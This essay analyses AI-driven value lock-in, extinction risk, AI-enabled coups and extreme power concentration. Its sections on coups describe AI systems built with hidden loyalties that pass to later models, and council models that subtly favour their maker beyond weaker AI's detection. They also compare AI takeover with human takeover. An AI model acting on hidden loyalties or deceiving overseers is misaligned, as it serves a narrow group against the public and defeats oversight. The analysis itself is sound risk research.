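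Past regimes have also fallen to foreign armies and to rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when it lost a world war. A world government would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and rulers whose soldiers, police and workers were all loyal machines would not need anyone's cooperation. Finnveden and his co-authors consider assigning an AI to watch each person, though they suspect that much less would be enough. In 2022, they put the cost of chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain at about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost some $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. Surveillance on that scale would require computing to become far cheaper, which they expect to happen.

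In "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are confident that an institution could store its goals accurately, and that once it dominated the world it could fend off threats. They are less sure that its AI systems would keep the intended goals, since nobody can list every possible cause of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years if it never met aliens. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime there could stagnate.

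These claims are about what is feasible, not whether anyone will do it. They also depend on someone solving alignment, at least for AI of roughly human ability. If nobody does, misaligned AI systems may end up in charge, so ordinary politics probably won't continue either.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single power would dominate in this way. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that MacAskill must be imagining a power that keeps its values stable and imposes them everywhere forever. The only scenario he finds remotely capable of producing such a power is "foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he is sceptical of it. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. But a billion years of control would still be long enough to matter to longtermists.

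MacAskill has since described forms of lock-in that don't require a single ruler. A country could make its own laws permanent and keep a stable share of world power. Two rivals could build AI systems that enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do. This would require people to understand the inner workings of AI systems much better than they do now.

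### Rulers who never die

Many dictatorships have ended when the dictator died. AI could change that by speeding up medical research, or by making it possible to run a ruler's mind on a computer. MacAskill imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them.

If nobody aged, the average dictator would hold power for only four more years, according to an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and his co-authors cite. Presumably coups, wars and revolts would still remove most dictators. The effect on ideology may be larger, since the economist Bryan Caplan, whom they also cite, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Immortality would therefore matter most for a ruler whom loyal machines already protected from other threats.

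Values could also outlast the people who hold them. After AGI, most new minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose what those minds want. MacAskill therefore thinks a permanent dictatorship might not need surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it. A free society could also halt moral progress, even with good intentions. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing each new generation to share current morals would end it.

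### The first division of space

Settling space could cause a lock-in even if nobody planned one. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to cross light years and then hit precise targets, while the defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defence is this much easier than attack, the first owners could keep their systems indefinitely. Those owners would be whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began if the rule were "finders keepers", or the richest groups if the systems were auctioned. Later trade could change who owned what, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

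Nobody knows whether defenders would have this advantage. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches favoured defence only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

Hutchinson doubted a forum user's claim that the first missions to other galaxies would probably lock in the values behind them. She replied to the user, OscarD, that people would probably launch probes fairly early and then overtake them with better ones. Whether they could do so depends on how fast the early probes travel. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 2,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away. A probe at 99% of light speed could leave up to 990 years later and still get there first. But if the early probe already travels at 99%, nothing that leaves more than about ten years after it can overtake it. For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, a later probe could leave up to about 25,000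 years afterwards and still arrive first, so early probes would need to travel even closer to the speed of light to avoid being overtaken.

MacAskill expects enough energy to be available for such speeds. He estimates that the Sun's total output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft at very close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. People who could collect that much energy would have little reason to use slow probes. Hutchinson accepted that much faster technological development would affect her objection.

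### How ten years of power could become permanent

Rulers would not need any of this technology at the start. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a dictator who is secure for only ten years but uses them to find ways of holding on for 20 more. Within that time, the regime reaches AGI and can entrench itself indefinitely. MacAskill calls this process, in which rulers use each period of power to secure a longer one, "lock-in escape velocity".

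This process could keep rulers in power for millions of years. Suppose each period of rule is twice as long as the one before, starting with ten years, and the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. They would then have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving twenty periods, which add up to more than ten million years. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. But if every period lasts ten years and the risk stays at 10%, they have a 35% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years.

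A gradual process is also easier to begin. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that rulers could spread the cost over time, develop the technology along the way and decide later exactly what to preserve. Some might start only to keep themselves safe. If AI packed centuries' worth of inventions and wars into a few years, they might need a far more stable world just to live out their natural lives.

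The same upheaval could also bring dominant groups down. Hutchinson points out that new technology has often shifted the balance of power, and that AI should produce new technology unusually fast. MacAskill replies that this disruption ends at "technological maturity", when society has made essentially every discovery it ever will. Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant group with vast numbers of loyal AI systems would be safe well before then, because no single invention would help a powerless group enough to defeat the dominant one.

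They could each be right about a different period. Fast change might topple today's governments, and whoever held power when it ended might then keep it permanently. Lock-in would then be likely but very hard to steer, since few people could predict which group would end up in power. These mechanisms explain how an effect might last, but MacAskill's argument also requires people to be able to predict whether the effect will be good or bad, and his case for that is weaker.

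### Results that would have come anyway

Work toward a permanent result may also have no permanent effect, because the result might have come about later anyway. Vasco Grilo, replying to Hutchinson, asked her to suppose that the European Union's ban on battery cages for chickens lasts forever. He estimated that passing the ban would end the use of cages only 3 to 10 years sooner. Even if campaigners had spent $10,000 less, he would expect the same number of caged chickens in a million years. Grilo doubted that work to prevent extinction was any different.

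His argument is strong for reforms that society will reach sooner or later, but weaker if there is a deadline. Suppose a lock-in will permanently fix farming law at some moment in the next 50 years, with every moment equally likely. A campaign that brings a ban forward by five years then has a one in ten chance of changing the far future, because the lock-in might fall within those five years and make permanent a ban that would otherwise have come too late.

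MacAskill relies on chains of this kind. At the symposium, he said that most of the long-term impact of today's choices comes through their effect on some later lock-in, much as one billiard ball strikes another. He named the rights of digital minds and the governance of space as plausible examples. The effect could disappear at any link, so early work isn't valuable just because the final outcome would last.

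### Does preventing extinction last?

Someone who prevents extinction this century has a lasting effect only if humanity doesn't die out soon afterwards. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, works out what follows from this in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in each one. The expected value of the future is then

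*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, humanity's expected future is four centuries long. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 2% per century, doing so raises it from 49 centuries to 50. The gain is one century in both cases, which is valuable but far less than the enormous figures longtermists usually attach to survival.

Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high should often value reducing it less. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. Assuming that later centuries will be better doesn't help much. Even if the value of each century grew with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century.

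Much larger numbers are possible if the danger soon passes. What Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the dangerous period. The idea is often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after it. Humanity can then expect 8,000 more centuries, and removing this century's risk raises the figure to 10,000.

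The same formula applies to institutions. An institution with a 50% chance of ending each century lasts one complete century on average, or two if we count the century in which it ends. The table counts only complete centuries.

| What might end | Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Expected centuries if this century's risk is zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
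| Humanity | 20% | 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanity | 20% | 0.01% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| An institution | 50% | 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| An institution | 50% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Protecting either an institution or humanity for a century does little for the far future if it stays as fragile as before. The large gain comes from lowering later risk. That gain is larger for the institution, but this doesn't make it the better thing to protect, because each extra century of the institution counts only for how much better it makes the world. If the world would be a tenth worse without it, 5,000 extra centuries of the institution are worth 500 centuries of human existence. The institution's 0.01% risk also has to include everything that could end it, including human extinction.

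The danger has to pass quickly as well. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, if the risk eventually falls to 0.01%. The cut is worth 160 centuries if the perilous period lasts two centuries, three centuries if it lasts 20, and a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time left.

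Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. People who think it is high usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will presumably be more powerful still. Some hope that humanity will become wiser or more united. A united world would have a stronger reason to reduce the risk than India or China has now, but not thousands of times stronger. Each country already contains over 15% of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect.

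Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the cause of the risk, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, as when equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

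He leaves aside the argument that AI could end the perilous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This omission matters because such an entity could probably preserve much more than human life. Anyone who expects humanity to become safe this way can hardly dismiss the idea that AI could also make a set of laws or values permanent.

Ben Millwood made a similar point about space in his reply to Hutchinson. People who expect the risk of extinction to become permanently low usually expect humanity to spread so widely that no single disaster could reach everyone. Millwood thought that spreading out might also protect ideas and social structures, giving them "the same shot at immortality it does us". He still considered it reasonable to believe that survival will become permanent and nothing else will. But that belief requires a reason to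 expect survival to last when ideas and social structures don't. The permanence of death isn't such a reason, because it doesn't make survival permanent.

Doubts about the time of perils don't favour work on values either. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert's podcast, Thorstad said that a high risk of extinction lowers the value of nearly everything done for the long term, including passing on good values. If humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries, better values can do good only for that long.

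Preventing human extinction would also matter less if another civilisation later took our place. MacAskill thinks another species on Earth probably would, and that if none did, there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space. If we put both chances at 50%, our part of space would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less than it first seems.

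### Is lock-in more likely than extinction?

MacAskill told Mogensen at the symposium that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction, especially if extinction meant the permanent loss of all intelligent life from Earth. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in, but he said he hadn't thought about it much and that a lot might depend on what people meant by lock-in. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published ten months later, MacAskill and Assadi make the milder claim that lock-in is "at least as likely as extinction".

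Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Finnveden and his co-authors say a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out falls sharply. They count human extinction as an example, so by their definition lock-in is at least as likely as extinction. The meaning of extinction matters too, since Mogensen and MacAskill disagree about whether a pandemic that killed everyone would permanently end intelligent life on Earth.

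Neither of them offered a calculation. MacAskill's essay relies mainly on the likely arrival of AGI and on the habits of people in power. In August 2025, he cited forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He draws his evidence about the powerful from history, including the crusade in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

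This is good evidence that rulers will try to entrench their beliefs once they can, but weaker evidence that those beliefs will last for millions of years, since Akhenaten tried and failed. MacAskill's argument that they could last that long depends on technology that nobody has yet used to run a state.

Overall, he expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. About two thirds would remain in 2100, so his estimate is more modest than talk of permanent rule might suggest.

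## How could AI put power in very few hands, and how likely is that?

A few people would have to gain power before they could make their rule permanent, and nobody has ever gained power alone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) and Dean Ball of OpenAI both start from rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and workers. Because these people can refuse to cooperate, even a harsh dictator has to share some power. Obedient AI that did these people's jobs would remove this limit.

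Refusal matters most during a coup. According to *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, political scientists model coups as coordination games, in which each officer's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. A plotter has to convince enough officers that the coup will succeed, which is hard in a democracy because officers have professional norms, most people regard the elected government as legitimate, and several institutions can each block the plan. These protections all depend on the plotter needing many people, and a plotter would not have to persuade machines that simply obeyed.

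Large projects need many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run, as 80,000 Hours notes. Even a billionaire has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to do the work, as Rose Hadshar explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Organisations also become inefficient beyond a certain size, and raising new workers takes years. Someone with enough computing power could instead run more copies of an AI.

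Hadshar also described labour as something valuable that nobody can take from a person, even by locking them up. If AI could do everything of economic value, most people would have nothing left to withhold. This would matter less if AI strengthened everyone equally, but she expects rich people to have much more computing power than others, and a few developers to have much better systems.

Her prediction depends on AI eventually being able to do most or all human work. She said that if AI had stopped improving at the time of the interview, she would have worried only about moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

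### Seizing power with AI

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. The three risk factors they identify are AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

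A head of state could insist that military AI systems put the leader's orders above the law. Armed forces would have good reason to be cautious, but fear of a rival might push them to adopt such systems before the safeguards were ready. A leader could also start without robot soldiers, by using obedient AI in the civilian government to run surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and to target political opponents, until the leader was strong enough to ignore the constitution. Strikes would achieve little afterwards, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who had supported the coup.

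In Hadshar's example, a head of state decides to cancel the next election. Normally officials would object or tell the press, and judges would rule against it. In her scenario, AI systems have replaced many of the people who might have resisted, and nobody has set up a way for those systems to report wrongdoing.

Hidden loyalties could give the same kind of power to someone outside government. An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the public while advancing the interests of one person or a small group. Officials or foreign states might arrange this, but Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI projects, especially those who have already replaced their staff with AI. A chief executive could have obedient systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation without anyone else knowing, and that generation would then pass it on to its successors. If the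 company then supplied the government and the armed forces, the executive might come to control both.

A few senior people in a company or government might keep for themselves AI systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. With this exclusive access, they could gain more and more power until they were able to stage a coup, without tampering with the AI that other people use. Such an advantage might come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and builds better AI, which then does the research faster still. This could turn a developer's modest lead into a large one.

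Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because outsiders would have to inspect a developer's most advanced systems with weaker AI.

These possibilities sound like science fiction, as 80,000 Hours admits, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. However, a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, so a plotter might succeed even if AI controlled only some of a country's forces.

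A more serious difficulty is that taking over one country would not by itself give the plotters control of the future. Even the most powerful government today doesn't make all the important decisions, so they would still have to overpower the rest of the world, outgrow it or reach an agreement with it. A coup therefore threatens the far future mainly if it happens in a country that leads in AI, or after power has already become very concentrated.

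Davidson compares AI-enabled coups with AI takeover in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post. The steps are nearly the same, except that in a coup the superhuman AI seizes power for the small group that controls it, not for itself. Someone who finds an AI takeover believable can hardly dismiss an AI-enabled coup by saying that AI could never overpower a modern state. But they can still think one is much more likely than the other, because a takeover requires alignment to fail, while a coup requires people who control the AI and want to use it to seize power.

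### Power without a coup

Hadshar worries about coups, but she also expects power to become concentrated through messier changes that would look more like ordinary politics. In the interview, she imagined a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates all approve of what those companies do. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and don't complain. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

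A longer scenario in her article for 80,000 Hours shows how a country might get there. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research. Its competitors, some of them in China, are only months behind, so the US government brings all American AI development under one council and gives Apex three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another company, but drops the idea when the council's economic models predict collapse if the merger fails. Those models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex in ways that less advanced AI can't detect. By 2035 the executives are able to seize the council openly but no longer need to.

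The executives in this story gain control without a coup, because their company is rich, its lead in AI is hard to match and everyone else relies on its systems to understand what is happening. In Hadshar's article, power grabs, economic change and the loss of public understanding strengthen one another. Wealth can buy political influence, for instance, and people who can't tell what is going on can't organise against it. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which cause matters most.

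Hadshar also doubts that existing checks and balances would hold, because they developed over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed. An election every four years does little to restrain a government if the most important decisions of a generation are all made within one term. Qureshi, who conducted the interview, wrote in a newsletter that the most important political question might be "whether elections continue to matter at all".

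The economic part of the argument is that governments look after their citizens partly out of self-interest, even in democracies, where they are supposed to do so anyway. Healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided nearly all of a government's revenue, most of those selfish reasons would disappear.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays named after the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries, develops this idea. A state that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people's education and ignore their demands, because it doesn't depend on their work. AI could put every state in that position, and companies too would have less reason to invest in people they no longer needed to hire. The LessWrong post makes a similar comparison and predicts that labour's share of the world's income, now about 55%, will fall as AI takes over more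 work. Income would move to the owners of capital, who are far fewer, whether the profits went to AI developers, chip makers or the businesses that use AI.

The comparison with oil states only partly supports the conclusion. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so income that doesn't depend on workers doesn't necessarily destroy strong institutions. But Norway still needs its people for other work, including running its army and civil service, and there has not yet been a democracy that didn't need its people for anything.

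### When nobody is in charge

Even the most powerful people might lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence through small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated attempt to seize power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because these systems don't work without them. As AI replaces people, the systems stop needing them, and their deliberate choices have less influence too.

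Competition drives the process. A company that keeps human workers when AI is cheaper and better loses business to one that replaces them. Managers and officials who refuse to hand their decisions to AI similarly lose out to those who agree. Governments could try to protect people's economic power, but the companies that profit from replacing them would spend some of the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would become richer and better able to resist the next attempt. Kulveit and his co-authors think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

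The outcome differs from a dictatorship because there might be no person in charge. It also may not require alignment to fail in the usual sense, since every AI system might do what its operator asked while competition left each operator with less and less choice about what to ask for.

This route is the least certain. If AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, the owners would have the means and a strong motive to stop before they lost control. They might agree to limit competition, and a few people would then rule after all. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, since pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. But their argument is stronger for the public as a whole than for a few dozen owners who could meet in one room.

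### A 23% chance?

Few people have tried to estimate how likely any of this is. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and someone solves alignment. The LessWrong post links to the original in Forethought's newsletter, so the estimate is not independent of the small circle that produced most of the research on the problem.

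In more than half of this risk, at least one of the people who take control is a head of government. The two largest routes are:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already has power at home and doesn't need a coup.
- The head of government of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company.

Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The figure isn't higher mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. An alliance with the head of government removes much of that obstacle. The company provides the AI, and the politician can discourage the police, the regulators and the army from interfering.

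How much power a head of government would have over the strongest AI depends partly on who builds it. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a workshop on whether a project led by the US government would be the first to build a very advanced system, which participants called AIR-10. Assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035, they put the chance at 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. Subject-matter experts estimated 40% and forecasters 28%. Participants thought the most likely form for such a project was a consortium led by the government, at 14%, and gave only 4% to a nationalised company. So they expected private companies to build it first, which would leave company and state able to check each other, at least until their leaders made a deal.

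nonplus describes the ranges around the 23% as wide. The numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, and the inputs to the model are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question down like this can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no new data about how the world works. Small errors in the inputs also multiply. Suppose a route has four steps and each has a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The route as a whole then has about a 6% chance. If each step has a 60% chance instead, the route has a 13% chance, and hardly anyone can tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance by instinct.

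Because of its cut-off of 25 people, the 23% figure would not include permanent control by a ruling party of 500 officials or by the owners of a few dozen companies, even though most people would lose their say in the future just as completely. It also leaves out gradual disempowerment if no group of people ends up in control.

Another LessWrong post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives a probability of more than 50% that the world is heading by default towards stable autocracy. This doesn't contradict the earlier estimate, because a stable autocracy could have many more than 25 people in charge or cover only some countries. The author argues that public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure, even combined, will be too weak to correct the problem if AI displaces workers at a realistic speed. In the author's simulation, the opportunity to intervene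 closes around 2027 under the main assumptions. That leaves society about a year to act, which is an unusually strong claim, and the author expects the post to be wrong in specific ways.

### What happens when the assumptions might fail

The 23% estimate is the chance that a tiny group will rule the world if superintelligence arrives this century and someone solves alignment. Anyone who doubts either condition has to multiply 23% by the probability that both are met. For example, if superintelligence has a 90% chance of arriving this century and alignment then has a 50% chance of success, the result is 0.23 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 10%.

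| Chance of superintelligence this century | If alignment then has a 90% chance of success | If 50% | If 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| 70% | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

These products leave out cases where a small group could take control with AI well short of superintelligence, or with AI that obeyed the group most of the time. The full probability of rule by fewer than 25 people is therefore somewhat higher than the table shows, though nonplus's summary gives no figure for those cases.

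The columns differ so much because a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys. If nobody solves alignment, an army of superintelligent machines is as dangerous to its commander as to everyone else. Progress on alignment therefore lowers the risk of an AI takeover but makes a human takeover more feasible. Someone as pessimistic about alignment as Colbourn has little reason to fear a dictator who would need it to succeed.

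Whether misaligned superintelligence or rule by a few people is the likelier danger depends on the chance that alignment succeeds. Suppose superintelligence arrives and alignment has a probability *a* of success. The chance of misaligned superintelligence is then 1 − *a*, and the chance that fewer than 25 people take control is 0.23*a*, if we accept the 23% figure. The two are equal when *a* is about 81%, and rule by a few people is likelier when *a* is higher. If alignment has an even chance of success, misaligned superintelligence is more than four times as likely as rule by a few. If only half of alignment failures led to an AI takeover, takeover by AI and by a few people would be equally likely when *a* is about 68%.

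Many longtermists who disagree about which danger is greater may therefore disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. The calculation also shows why power concentration could seem more urgent to people who became more hopeful about alignment, even if they learned nothing new about dictators.

### What could stop a small group

A strong objection to scenarios in which a chief executive takes over the world is that a government could stop the company. Governments have courts, police and armies, while companies depend on buildings, electricity and staff that a government can reach. nonplus already accounts for this, which is why the company routes add up to only 8%. The objection fails if the government can't see the danger, as when it relies on AI with hidden loyalties, or if the company improves its AI faster than officials can react. It also doesn't apply when a head of government seizes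 power. Legislators, judges, officials and officers would have to stop that leader, and AI could replace many of the people they depend on.

Rivals are another obstacle. If several companies and countries have AI of similar quality, none of them can easily overpower the rest, and each has reason to expose the others' plans. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this balance of power might arise without any special effort. An intelligence explosion might never begin, or might end early and let slower developers catch up. Developers might also rely less on expensive initial training, which would let more companies compete at the frontier, and competition might keep improving the AI available to the public.

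This is probably the best reason to think that 25 people is too small a number, but it is a weaker reason to expect ordinary people to keep their influence. As the LessWrong post points out, automation moves power from workers to the owners of capital even if many competing groups own that capital. Competition between ten AI companies might prevent any one of them from ruling alone and still leave a former lorry driver with nothing to bargain with. Rivals also can't prevent a coup in a country where all the main AI suppliers already answer to the government.

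Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would give only limited protection against concentrated power, because running AI on a large scale takes huge numbers of advanced chips. A few companies dominate the making of those chips and the data centres that house them. A government that controlled the chip supply could use it to stop a dangerous project, but it could also keep powerful AI for itself.

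The time it takes to build chips and power stations might slow every developer, and even the leading one couldn't create an unlimited AI workforce overnight. Some human jobs would probably survive too. The LessWrong post lists work that the law protects, perhaps including medicine and law, and work for which customers want a human, such as caring for people or leading a congregation. These jobs would keep some people in paid work but give them little power over a determined ruler. A government that no longer needed lawyers could change the rules that protected them, and a strike by priests would be unlikely to stop its army.

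The record of past democracies is more reassuring. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen. The LessWrong post puts that level at roughly $14,000 per person in today's money. Its author now doubts the rule because of Turkey but thinks the general pattern holds. By this measure, the democracies that lead in AI should be very safe, and AI would presumably make them richer still. But the pattern comes entirely from countries that needed their workers and soldiers. If wealth protects democracy by giving citizens more bargaining power, wealth that machines produce for a few owners might not protect it at all. It might still do so if wealth works by making people content and less willing to risk a conflict.

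Almost everyone, including most powerful people today, would also want to prevent such an outcome. A tiny ruling group would exclude most generals, senators and billionaires, and 80,000 Hours expects them to fight hard to keep what they have. But they would have to recognise the danger while they still had enough power to act. This would be easier if AI improved slowly and the leading developers let outsiders see what their systems could do than if one developer pulled far ahead within a few months and kept its best systems secret.

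## How bad would permanent rule by a few people be?

Permanent rule by a few people would be an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed most of humanity's potential, and that would depend almost entirely on what the rulers wanted. If they governed well, even a likely takeover would deserve little of longtermists' attention.

People living under the regime would lose their say in how they live, and perhaps their freedom or their lives. The rulers might also waste the long-term future by using the resources of other stars badly for billions of years. Either harm could happen without the other, since a dictator could make everyone on Earth rich and still waste the galaxies, or terrorise Earth but leave the galaxies to people who used them well.

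| Ruler | Life under the regime | Use of the long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| Generous and willing to learn | Rich and mostly free | Possibly close to the best |
| Vain or easily satisfied | Comfortable | Monuments to the ruler, or empty space |
| Devoted to an ideology | Comfortable for believers, harsh for others | Whatever the ideology demands |
| Cruel to people nearby, uninterested in the rest | Terrible near the ruler | Possibly good far away |
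| Sadistic or vengeful on a huge scale | Terrible | Worse than nothing |

Even specialists have thought little about which of these to expect. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar admitted that her reasons for thinking extreme power concentration bad were "very woolly", mostly common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. She also mentioned an argument that any dictator would eventually reflect and do good, and a counterargument that a lone dictator might never reflect, in which case most of the future's value would be lost.

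### Who would take power?

A ruler's character matters most when nobody can stop them. *What is malevolence?*, a post on the EA Forum, defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's wellbeing, or to fail to value it. It estimates that at least 2% of people meet the criteria for psychopathy, and that a similar share meet those for narcissistic personality disorder. In one study of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. The share who would torture people if they had absolute power is probably much smaller, because agreeing with a survey statement is very different from torturing someone.

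People who seize power are not a random sample of the population. If 2% of people are psychopaths and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to end up in control, about 17% of rulers would be psychopaths. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the real one could be lower because psychopathy often comes with an impulsiveness that ruins careers.

A participant in the forum discussion *How to make the future better* argued that AI might weaken this selection, because taking over with AI could require less political manoeuvring and more technical foresight. That may be true of a company executive, but the argument is less reassuring about heads of government, who reach office through ordinary politics and are involved in more than half of the risk that nonplus estimated.

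A ruler with sincere ideals could be as dangerous as a selfish one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. A commenter on that post expected the worst future outcomes to come from fanatics and malevolent people, not from "pure conquerors", who only want to rule. A conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever and might be willing to bargain. One person can also be both malevolent and fanatical. Stalin probably had strong malevolent traits, yet he repeatedly risked prison and death for communism.

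Sharing power among a small group would change the risk of malevolent rule without removing it. If 3% of potential rulers were dangerously malevolent, a group of 25 chosen independently would have a 53% chance of including at least one. But that person would have to overcome the other 24 members, whereas a lone malevolent ruler would face no opposition.

### Would secure power make a ruler better?

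Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, thinks most rulers would turn out well. Herd gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good results if one person gains secure control of artificial superintelligence (ASI), and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones. Herd argues for this view at length in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), and debated the question with a pseudonymous user in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026).

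Herd argues that past rulers did so much harm because they needed their subjects' labour or land, feared overthrow, and heard lies from their own officials. In the Soviet Union, for instance, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have accurate information, nothing to fear and no need for anyone's labour. Making every subject richer than a king would cost such a ruler almost nothing. Herd also expects most people to feel more goodwill than malice, and such a ruler would have centuries to reflect, so Herd thinks that "secure power probably purifies".

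Herd's opponent, cousin_it, draws the opposite lesson from history. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo committed atrocities, and cousin_it attributes the difference to how much power he had over each group. The early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour, but that did not protect them. Herd answers that settlers wanted their land, while a ruler with superintelligence could get resources elsewhere. A commenter on Herd's essay was unpersuaded, arguing that people who harm others for a small profit care very little about them, whatever their incentives.

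Herd's argument is stronger for people living under the regime than for the long-term future. A ruler who cared only slightly about others could easily keep them comfortable. But using billions of galaxies well would require the ruler to want that more than any pet project. Herd expects rulers to keep many resources for such projects and accepts that this might be a moral tragedy compared with the best outcomes.

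Reflection could close that gap, but a ruler would have to choose it. If a ruler has a 0.1% chance each day of asking the AI for help in becoming wiser, the chance of asking within ten years is about 97%. But if there is also a 0.3% chance each day that the ruler asks for a change that rules out further reflection, such as unshakeable faith in a creed, only a quarter of rulers would ask for wisdom first. One reader of the debate added that moral progress often starts with discomfort, which a ruler with unlimited entertainment could avoid forever.

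Other people might also fail to correct the rulers. Rulers have usually preferred flatterers, and cousin_it expects them to want a "yes-man AI". Herd replies that a ruler would have to ask for flattery explicitly, and would remember having done so. But Herd concedes that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this will lead rulers to tell their AI to flatter them.

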